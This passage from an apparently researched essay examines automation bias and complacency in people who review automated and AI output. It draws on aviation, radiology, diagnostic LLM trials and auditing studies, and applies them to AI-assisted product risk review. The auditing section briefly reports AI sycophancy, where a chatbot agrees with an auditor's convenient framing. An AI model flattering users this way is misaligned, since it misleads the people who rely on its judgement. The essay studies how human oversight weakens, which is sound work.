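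The pilots' explanations for the shutdown are harder to defend. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that they recalled several other signs of fire that had not been there. A risk reviewer might just as sincerely remember checking an AI's assessment against the design documents when they hadn't, so asking reviewers whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

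### Where the attention goes

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias have much the same cause. When a person has several jobs and a machine does one of them well, checking the machine almost never turns up a problem, so the person's attention moves to the jobs that still need it. When nothing goes wrong, the person checks even less.

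Eventually the person treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that all is well. This is usually right, because a good machine would have raised an alarm if there were a problem, but there is also no alarm when the machine misses a hazard. In a risk review, a reviewer who has seen a hundred good lists will tend to take a list of eight hazards to mean that there is no ninth.

People can miss a machine's mistakes even when they look at the evidence. In experiments with automated aids, some people skip the checks, some see information that contradicts the machine but discount it, and others look at that information without taking it in. Someone could therefore open every document behind an AI's assessment and still agree with it for no good reason.

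Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't watch a display closely for much more than half an hour when hardly anything happens on it. Taking over also demands more skill than routine operation, and the operator now gets less practice.

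Bainbridge also noticed that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check how it reached each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. AI risk review has the same problem. The flawed chemical-plant worksheets in Lee and colleagues' test would probably have looked acceptable to a reviewer.

### Experts, training and a second pair of eyes

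Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency. Mosier adds that experience can work against pilots, because they may see what they expect to see. A privacy specialist who has reviewed fifty contact-suggestion tools knows what a normal one looks like, which helps them spot a missing safeguard but may also lead them to decide that the fifty-first is normal before they have checked it properly.

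Adding a second person made no measurable difference in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid they used failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, they missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. A parallel study of professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no single pilots for comparison.

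The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so a second reviewer with nothing else to do might well catch more. But Skitka cites older research in which people put in less effort when they worked in a group. In one task, which involved spotting brief flashes of light, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. If two managers must both approve a launch, each may assume that the other has read the assessment properly.

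Skitka also tried different training and displays. Telling people that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect. Neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each one, which is roughly what a company does when it adds a box saying "I have checked the AI's output" to a form. People who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this teaching did not reduce omissions.

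Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are consistent with that, but reducing one kind of error by about a third is still worthwhile. It makes sense that training helped only with wrong instructions. People who have learned to be suspicious can check an instruction against a gauge, but when the aid misses an event, they have no instruction to check. Likewise, a risk reviewer can dispute a hazard on the AI's list far more easily than they can think of one that is missing.

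### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some researchers consider the word "complacency" a mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues note that NASA's system for classifying aviation incidents defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance". This definition attributes a state of mind to a pilot when often the only evidence is that the pilot missed something. Dekker and Hollnagel made this objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that such terms replace one label with another and are almost impossible to disprove. If investigators infer a reviewer's complacency from a missed hazard, they cannot then use it to explain why the reviewer missed the hazard.

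Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a count of missed failures can't show that someone was complacent. Nobody can watch everything at once, so a sensible person checks each source of information about as often as it needs. A very reliable machine needs only occasional checks, and even someone monitoring it perfectly would miss some failures between them. To call someone complacent, a researcher would have to show that they checked less often than they should have.

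The early experiments are open to this criticism. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, even though they also had to supervise the computer. People who concentrated on the joystick were partly following instructions.

But the results don't fit a purely rational account either. Rational people would have watched more closely when the computer missed seven faults per block than when it missed two, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. With so few participants, they could easily have overlooked one, so this is only weak evidence. The rational account more easily explains why people performed better when the computer's reliability kept changing, since such a machine is worth watching.

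It is harder to explain why students followed the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment as a sensible way to save effort, because they could have caught the errors by glancing at the same screen. Still, they had to keep doing the joystick task throughout, and pressing the wrong button had no consequences for them.

Parasuraman and Manzey accept that missing a machine's failure is not enough to show complacency. They cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed a failure had often looked less at the underlying data. They also compare how well people detect problems with and without the machine's help, which doesn't require guessing what anyone was thinking. Complacency in this sense is a measurable drop in checking, and its cause is a separate question.

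The critics are probably right that much of this behaviour is reasonable for the individual. Suppose an AI reviewer misses a serious hazard in one product out of 200, and a person who searches for four hours without its help finds half of those hazards. That person will find one missed hazard per 400 searches on average, which takes 1,600 hours, or most of a working year, and costs $160,000 at $100 an hour. That may be worth paying for a company whose product could injure thousands of people, but the person searching spends months finding nothing while the queue grows, so it is no surprise if the searches get shorter.

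If reviewers stop checking as a sensible response to their workload and to how rarely they find errors, replacing them won't solve the problem, because their replacements will soon do the same. Looking for more careful reviewers would make sense if the cause were simply carelessness.

### From the cockpit to the risk review

The conditions that produced complacency in the simulator are common in risk review. Reviewers have many cases and a deadline, and the AI handles most cases well. Its consistency, which Protti counts among its benefits at Meta, may also make people less watchful. Research suggests an opposite danger, that people start to ignore a machine that raises too many false alarms. If an AI reviewer lists sixty hazards for every minor feature, its users could start to skim the lists.

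The simulator percentages don't carry over to risk review. Participants had ten seconds to notice a faulty gauge, whereas a risk reviewer may have days and can reread the documents. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply the idea of automation bias to AI through incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US air defence. They find that it can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, but these cases also come from operating vehicles and weapons, and desk work may be different.

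The biggest difference is how soon people learn that the machine was wrong. Mosier describes the information in a modern cockpit as close to 100% accurate when the instruments agree. A pilot who doubts one display can compare it with others within seconds.

In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. But the aircraft was in a different mode, in which the same setting of "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and it crashed into a mountainside. The information that could have saved them was in the cockpit, but the wrong setting looked very much like the right one.

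A risk reviewer has no such instruments. If the AI misses the man with three friends in the class, the contacts tool launches and appears to work well. Months later a girl blocks him, or her parents complain to the school. Even if she reports him in the app, the report goes to a moderator who deals with his account and has no reason to look up the review. The reviewer never hears about it and counts the case as another the AI got right.

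A clean record can be very weak evidence that an AI reviewer is reliable. Suppose a company has launched 300 features after AI review and knows of no serious hazard that the AI missed. If every miss came to light, the company could be 95% confident that the AI misses such a hazard in fewer than about 1% of reviews (three divided by 300). If the company traces only one miss in ten back to a review, the same record is compatible with a miss rate of about 10%, or 30 missed hazards.

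In experiments with automated aids, seeing the aid fail changes people's behaviour more than a run of successes does. This helps in a cockpit, where a pilot who catches one false alarm will be more careful with the next. In risk review, people don't see most of the failures that would have this effect, so there is little to reduce their trust.

The machine can also get worse without anyone noticing. Tan describes how hard such automation is to supervise, because people have to infer the drop in reliability from a few scattered errors. An AI reviewer may change overnight when a supplier updates the model, or when an organisation replaces it, as the FDA did with Elsa. Staff may keep trusting the new model because of the old one's record.

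The delay is worse for products that contain AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems are improving rapidly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. By the time a company learns what its reviewers missed in one version of a chatbot, it may have released several more.

Risk reviewers have more time than pilots to look for themselves, but companies can easily take that time away. In a later study that Mosier describes, pilots who saw conflicting information generally slowed down and checked more of it, but under time pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

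## Do medical experts catch an AI's mistakes?

Doctors' work resembles risk review more than pilots' work does. Doctors usually have minutes rather than seconds to decide, they weigh evidence that can support several conclusions, and they have received computer advice on it for decades. Researchers can also mix wrong advice in with the right advice and count how much of the wrong advice doctors accept. Doctors catch some of the errors but accept many others, and even very experienced specialists are sometimes misled.

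### Before language models

The standard reference is a review of 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields. It is part of Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), and Goddard also published it with Roudsari and Wyatt. Four of the medical studies were similar enough to combine. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

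When the computer was wrong, people who had its output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without it. After weighting the four studies, Goddard put the relative increase in risk at 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Wrong advice therefore caused roughly 12 extra mistakes per 100 cases. The other 42 would have happened anyway because the cases were hard, so counting every agreement with a wrong computer as automation bias exaggerates the problem.

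Four other studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a tool, and between 6% and 11% of all answers went from right to wrong. In at least two of the studies, more answers went from wrong to right. In one, 12% of diagnoses improved and 6% got worse. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of all answers, or about a quarter of those that had been right at the start, went from right to wrong. Some of these tools were closer to reference libraries than to AI reviewers, so the clinicians had to find the misleading information themselves.

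People were more likely to follow wrong advice if they trusted the tool and doubted their own judgement. Inexperience with the task, a heavy workload and a prominent display of the advice also seemed to increase the risk. The findings were inconsistent, though. In one study, harder cases led people to inspect the data more closely, and in another, people who knew the tool well monitored it less. Goddard warns that few of the studies set out to measure the effect of wrong advice, and that the medical ones rarely reported how often the tool was right.

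*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and it led to unnecessary drugs in 10%.

### Radiologists and wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for every mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

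| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated an average of two or three of the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested a wrong rating. Even very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, rated only five or six correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to accept a rating that was too high, which in practice would tend to mean more tests for healthy women.

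The gaps in the table overstate the harm from wrong advice. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so part of each gap may be there because correct suggestions improved the ratings. Real systems also make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient was affected if a radiologist rated an image incorrectly. However, so many errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, if they noticed them.

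In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers judged these wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience helped, but with so few readers the study can't show that experts are unaffected, and the mammogram results suggest otherwise.

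In both experiments the AI reported something false, whereas a small study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, tested omissions. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening, but its direction matches the omission errors in the flight simulator.

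### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test with a language model, which ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. Half the physicians received the real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

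Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six cases, as they appear to, the drop on the three with errors was probably larger.

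Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. The course was not enough to protect them from flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

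*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment that did find such a drop. In simulated cases, 223 health professionals made much better decisions when AI gave them correct advice, but their accuracy fell significantly below its starting level when the advice was wrong.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure. Unlike any single human colleague, though, an AI reviewer can write the first draft of every assessment at a company.

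### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

To catch an AI's mistakes, an expert needs to be able to do the work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) raised the possibility that this ability fades quickly. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

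Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the earlier period and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the later one. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, or 39 more. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be small or very large. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69).

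Sánchez objects that this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment. Detection rates might have changed for other reasons, such as the season. The patients may also have differed, for example if staff reserved the AI for certain kinds of patient. Three months in one country can't show whether a loss lasts or happens in other specialties.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for a highlighted box and looked less carefully when none could appear. If so, a reminder might be enough to restore the old rate. Lost skill would take longer to recover. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill among doctors, so the study is little more than a reason to measure unaided performance. Risk reviewers need this skill even while the AI is running, because they have to find the hazards it leaves out.

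### Trials in which the advice helped

Doctors detect more adenomas during colonoscopy when the AI is switched on. Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which similar tools raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. In the first trial, the additional growths detected were mostly small. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer, but a large Swedish trial of breast screening found more cancers with AI support.

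Language models have also helped in several experiments. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including the mistakes it naturally made, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the radiologists who worked alone. The other two groups' gains, of 5.0 and 2.5 points, could have been due to chance.

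Radiologists agreed with wrong advice most often when GPT-4 gave them a ranked list of diagnoses. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The figure was 25% to 31% with a single diagnosis and 30% with full reasoning. The result with the list is surprising because doctors write such lists to keep alternatives in mind. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in the different formats.

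The gain from written reasoning has the same problem, because GPT-4 was also right more often in that format (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 always got right or always got wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They still found a benefit in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct. Wrong diagnoses were not noticeably more persuasive with written reasoning than on their own.

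*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that when the model gave a biased answer, physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so they apparently sensed a problem but could not correct it. The estimates are too imprecise to determine how large the harm was.

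Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a tool that listens to consultations and suggests diagnoses in real time. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. With the tool, the doctors included a correct diagnosis among their three best guesses 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it. Doctors working without the tool weren't allowed to look anything up, so the comparison favors the tool. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

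Unlike in the mammogram study, the tool in this trial also ran, unseen, during the consultations without AI, so Cusacovich and colleagues could see how often doctors made the tool's mistakes without its help. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis, but so did 38.8% of those who had not seen it. The 17-point difference may reflect over-reliance, though with so few doctors it could also be chance (P = 0.09). A company could make the same comparison with an AI reviewer by running it silently on cases that people assess alone.

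In another trial, access to a language model made no measurable difference to physicians' scores. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians scored 76%, the ones with only conventional resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't measure the cause. NEJM Clinician reports that the 92 physicians in a different trial made significantly better decisions about complex cases when they had GPT-4.

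Experts may be especially inclined to reject a machine's advice. Medical Economics, a trade publication, describes this reluctance as strongest among highly trained people, including physicians. It cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. If this reluctance does hold such teams back, simply making reviewers more sceptical could worsen their results, because they also have to accept the AI's correct findings, including hazards they would not have thought of.

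### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the trials measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors working alone get 70% of cases right. With AI advice, they get 85% right when the advice is correct and 40% when it is wrong. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the doctors will be right in 80.5% of cases overall, and researchers measuring overall accuracy will conclude that the tool is a success. Researchers who deliberately insert errors will find that accuracy on those cases falls from 70% to 40% and conclude that the tool is dangerous. Both conclusions are correct. With these numbers, the AI has to be right in two-thirds of cases for doctors to be as accurate with it as without it.

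How easy an answer is to check probably matters too. A doctor can check a colonoscopy tool by looking at the spot it has boxed on the bowel wall, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this explains why AI helped with detection but not in Goh and colleagues' trial, but stresses that nobody has tested it directly. The review of AI in medical education likewise says that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

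But experts can have the evidence in front of them and still miss an AI's mistakes. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could see the mammogram and a heat map that supposedly showed the AI's analysis, yet most of them followed most of the wrong ratings. A rating is a judgement about what the image means, and looking again at a highlighted area doesn't settle it. Risk reviewers face the same difficulty when they judge severity and likelihood, which AI reviewers also do worse than listing hazards.

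Experienced people are less likely to be misled by wrong advice, but they also have less to gain from good advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, those who had been least accurate before using AI gained the most. Overall, 65 students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change, so feeling strongly influenced by the AI was no sign that it had helped. Junior staff who use a company's AI reviewer could therefore improve the most on average and also be the most uncritical in accepting its errors.

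There is less evidence on time pressure. Goddard expected it to increase reliance, but none of the language-model trials compared rushed with unhurried physicians. The flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they were hardly rushed, with an average of 12.5 minutes per case. The Spanish doctors took 10.7% longer when they used the AI. A company that introduces an AI reviewer mainly to save time may not get the benefits that trials found when doctors spent more time.

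### What a risk reviewer can see

Doctors can miss serious problems with a tool even though they see the patients themselves. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated the model. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez recounts. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to judge how the model performed overall.

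Radiologists can compare an AI's rating with the image, but a risk reviewer often has less to go on. A reviewer who receives an AI assessment of the contacts tool may have only the product team's description, which the AI also used. If that description leaves out the adult accounts, the assessment probably will too, and comparing the two won't reveal the omission. An AI's errors should therefore be harder to spot in risk review than in medicine. This is an inference from how the two jobs work, as none of these trials compared them.

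Physicians in several of the trials also worked from written descriptions, so those trials are more like product safety reviews than the ones with scans. But researchers write or select such cases so that a capable doctor can reach the right answer. A product team doesn't describe its own feature with that aim, and may not know which missing details would matter.

Risk reviewers have options that the physicians in these trials lacked. They can question the engineers, read the code, or open a test account for a fictional 14-year-old and see whether adults appear among the twenty suggestions. These checks would give them evidence independent of the description. A test account would not reveal every hazard, however, because the tool ranks the man with three friends in the class highly only after real pupils have accepted him.

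## What happens when auditors rely on AI?

An auditor examines a company's accounts and signs a public opinion on whether they give a fair picture. The company prepares the accounts, pays the auditor and wants a clean opinion. The auditor has a deadline and limited hours, and often can't prove that a figure is right because many figures are estimates, such as how many loans will go unpaid. Risk review is more like auditing than like flying or medicine, because auditors get much of their evidence from people who want approval, just as risk reviewers rely on a product team's description of its own contacts tool.

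Auditing standards require professional scepticism. Elkadi's *From Tradition to Technology* quotes the international definition, which is to have a questioning mind, watch for signs of error or fraud, and assess evidence critically. A sceptical auditor looks for problems, as a risk reviewer should, and also asks why the client chose a particular method or left out a document.

Auditors have some protection that risk reviewers usually lack. They belong to an outside firm, and regulators inspect their files. Risk reviewers mostly work for the company that wants to launch the product, so they probably face at least as much pressure to agree.

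### When the AI contradicts the client

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors take a warning from an AI as seriously as one from a colleague. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience, who worked on the audit of a fictional bank.

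Banks have to set money aside for loans that borrowers may not repay, and the amount depends partly on the value of the borrowers' property. This bank had valued the property generously. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million, but the bank did not want to change its figures. All the auditors saw the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system.

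The bank's method also varied. In one version it applied market data to every property in the same way, and in the other it relied on the judgement of its loan officers and analysts. The table shows the average correction the auditors proposed, in millions of dollars.

| How the bank valued the property | Warning from human specialists | Warning from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market data | 19.81 | 11.20 |
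| Staff judgement | 22.13 | 19.94 |

When the bank used market data, auditors asked for a much smaller correction if the warning came from the AI. The difference was small enough to be due to chance when the bank relied on its staff's judgement. Although the market data looked objective, the bank had chosen it and could have changed the result by using a different price index.

On a seven-point scale, the auditors agreed about equally strongly that their firm considered the AI (5.61) and the specialists (5.92) credible sources. The difference appeared only when they had to weigh the warning against the client's evidence. A company that surveys its staff about their trust in an AI reviewer could therefore miss the problem.

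The result is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers left out 29 participants who answered questions about the case incorrectly. When those participants were included, the combined effect of the AI and the market data was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the auditors had used AI in an audit, so today's auditors might react differently.

More recent experiments suggest that auditors' feelings about their own skills matter too. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) asked highly experienced auditors to write about either their strongest or weakest professional skill. The weakest was often a digital one. The auditors then assessed an aggressive estimate by a client's management, with advice from a specialist who correctly pointed out the problem. In some versions, the specialist had relied heavily on AI.

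In *Study*, an article from the University of Illinois, Moone (2026) reports that auditors who had just written about their weakest skill gave the AI-heavy advice less weight and considered the specialist less competent, while those who had written about their strongest skill did not. A second experiment added a neutral group, who described their commute to work. The auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-heavy advice more weight than this group did.

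Peecher and colleagues present the writing exercise as an inexpensive way to reduce resistance to AI. But the specialist was right in every version, so the experiments can't show whether confident auditors also accept more bad advice. A company would need to know that before trying the exercise on its risk reviewers.

Auditors may also neglect a warning because they did not help build the test that produced it. NC State (2025), the university of one of the researchers, summarises an experiment in which a data analysis revealed a possible sign of fraud. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to follow up on the sign if they had not helped develop the analysis. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that people feel less ownership of a test they inherit. The same may apply to AI reviewers, since few risk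 reviewers will have helped build the one their company uses.

In an experiment on difficult financial reporting choices, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (*On humans and AI*, 2026) found that people followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation. Without one, they seemed to discount the advice and sometimes moved against it. Explanations therefore seem to help when the advice is right, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation may contain unsupported claims, so an auditor still has to check it against the evidence.

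### When the tool makes agreement easier

Auditors can also rely too much on a tool, a tendency called automation bias, even though their profession requires them to question what they are told. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, predicted that auditors would use a tool's cues instead of searching for information themselves and would become less sceptical. The results matched this prediction.

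What auditors hear about a tool can change how much they rely on it. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford) reports another experiment, in which auditors were more willing to take advice from an algorithm that could learn. Gies Business (2025), Ulla's business school, advises firms to be open about whether their systems adapt, because the description affects trust.

Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, showed how the description of a data analysis tool can combine with pressure from a superior to influence auditors. They asked 84 auditors to judge a client's valuation of one of its businesses. The client had valued the business highly enough to avoid a write-down, but the researchers had planted errors in the file which implied that the valuation was too high. They told some auditors that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been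 too sceptical, and told others that the partner thought those audits had not been sceptical enough. They also described the tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports that auditors gave more weight to evidence in the client's favour when the partner wanted less scepticism and they believed the tool was sophisticated. The effect disappeared when the tool was described as less sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference. Koreff and Perreault explain that a sophisticated tool made auditors expect a better evaluation from the partner if they reached the conclusion the client preferred.

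Some auditors in these experiments ignored AI and others relied on their tools, but both mistakes led them towards the client's figure. Accepting a warning means arguing with the client and spending more hours on the audit, which an auditor can avoid by accepting reassurance. A risk reviewer has the same reasons to doubt an AI that flags the contacts tool two days before launch and to welcome one that clears it.

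This account is plausible, but the experiments don't prove it. Commerford's and Peecher's teams tested only advice that contradicted the client, so their results could also mean that some auditors discount AI whatever it concludes. A better test would give some auditors AI advice that contradicts the client's figure and others AI advice that supports it, with equally good evidence for each.

Incentives affect auditors' judgement, but Zhou (2025), in *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, found that they had less influence when auditors focused on the task itself and how to do it. AI may add to the problem by agreeing too readily. In *Accounting Research & AI* (August 2026), the AICPA, the American accountants' association, warned its members about over-reliance on AI and about its sycophancy, or tendency to agree with its user. An auditor who asks a chatbot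 whether a client's treatment is acceptable may get the convenient answer partly because of how they phrased the question.

### What regulators have found

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed how the country's six largest audit firms check their automated tools. Its *Thematic Review* (June 2025) found that all six firms tested tools before giving them to audit teams, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. After that, they mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. None formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse.

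One firm had targets for how often teams should use certain tools, which can encourage staff to use a tool whether or not it helps. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in its approval documents, although others said they covered these in training and guidance.

KPMG used AI to scan millions of transactions for anomalies, and Deloitte used it to review board minutes and complex contracts, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). KPMG's tool performs a kind of triage, so people may pay little attention to a fraudulent transaction that receives a low score. The firms accepted that their existing checks might not cover the particular risks of AI, and the UK's Financial Reporting Council urged them to make their planned changes as soon as possible.

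The review doesn't show that the tools did harm. It describes the firms in 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar assistants, so their practices may have improved since. The FRC (2025) said that AI tools could greatly improve audits if firms used them responsibly, but without measurements, the firms couldn't know whether their tools were improving audits.

Firms interviewed by Seethamraju and Hecimovic said they were prepared for complacency and loss of skill. They planned to introduce AI in a controlled way and to train junior auditors. These precautions are sensible, but a firm can't tell whether they work without measuring the results. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) found that most of the largest firms were still improving their systems for managing quality, but that this did not always lead to consistently good audits. Good procedures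 for approving an AI tool are likewise only weak evidence that people use it well.

The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has published recommendations from a working group on technology. It has also postponed QC 1000, its new standard for how firms control audit quality, according to its staff's update for the American Accounting Association. In 2026 the board announced a council to modernise its inspections, according to the Association's *Auditing Section Newsletter* (2026). Neither regulator seems to have published an inspection finding that AI caused an audit to fail. This is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors would struggle to trace a failure to a tool whose effects the firm doesn't monitor.

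### An accounting firm that forgot how to do the work

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. The firm kept accounts for other companies, including records of how their buildings, machines and vehicles lost value over time. This was hard because the accounts and the tax return can spread the loss differently. If a machine that costs €100,000 loses €10,000 of its value in the first year in the accounts but €25,000 on the tax return, someone has to track the €15,000 difference. They have to track such differences for every machine, for years, while the tax rules change.

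In 2008, AccComp introduced a program that did nearly all of this. The accountants entered the prices and chose a method, and the program produced finished reports in the tax form's format. It was extremely reliable, and the tax office almost stopped querying the firm's reports, which it used to do often.

The accountants then stopped checking the reports before submitting them, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer. The program could explain its calculations, but the staff rarely used that function.

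The accountants also stopped learning. The program's maker updated it whenever the law changed, so they saw little reason to follow the changes themselves. One recalled losing interest during training because everything was already "thought out behind the software". She and a colleague, who had both joined around the time the program arrived, never learned the finer points of the work.

Managers had foreseen some of this and had appointed one expert to attend outside courses and teach the others. But they only encouraged the other accountants to attend such courses, and never tested their skills. The program saved time and caused no visible problems, so the managers had no obvious reason to be stricter. As the accountants forgot more, the work would have been harder without the program, so they depended on it even more.

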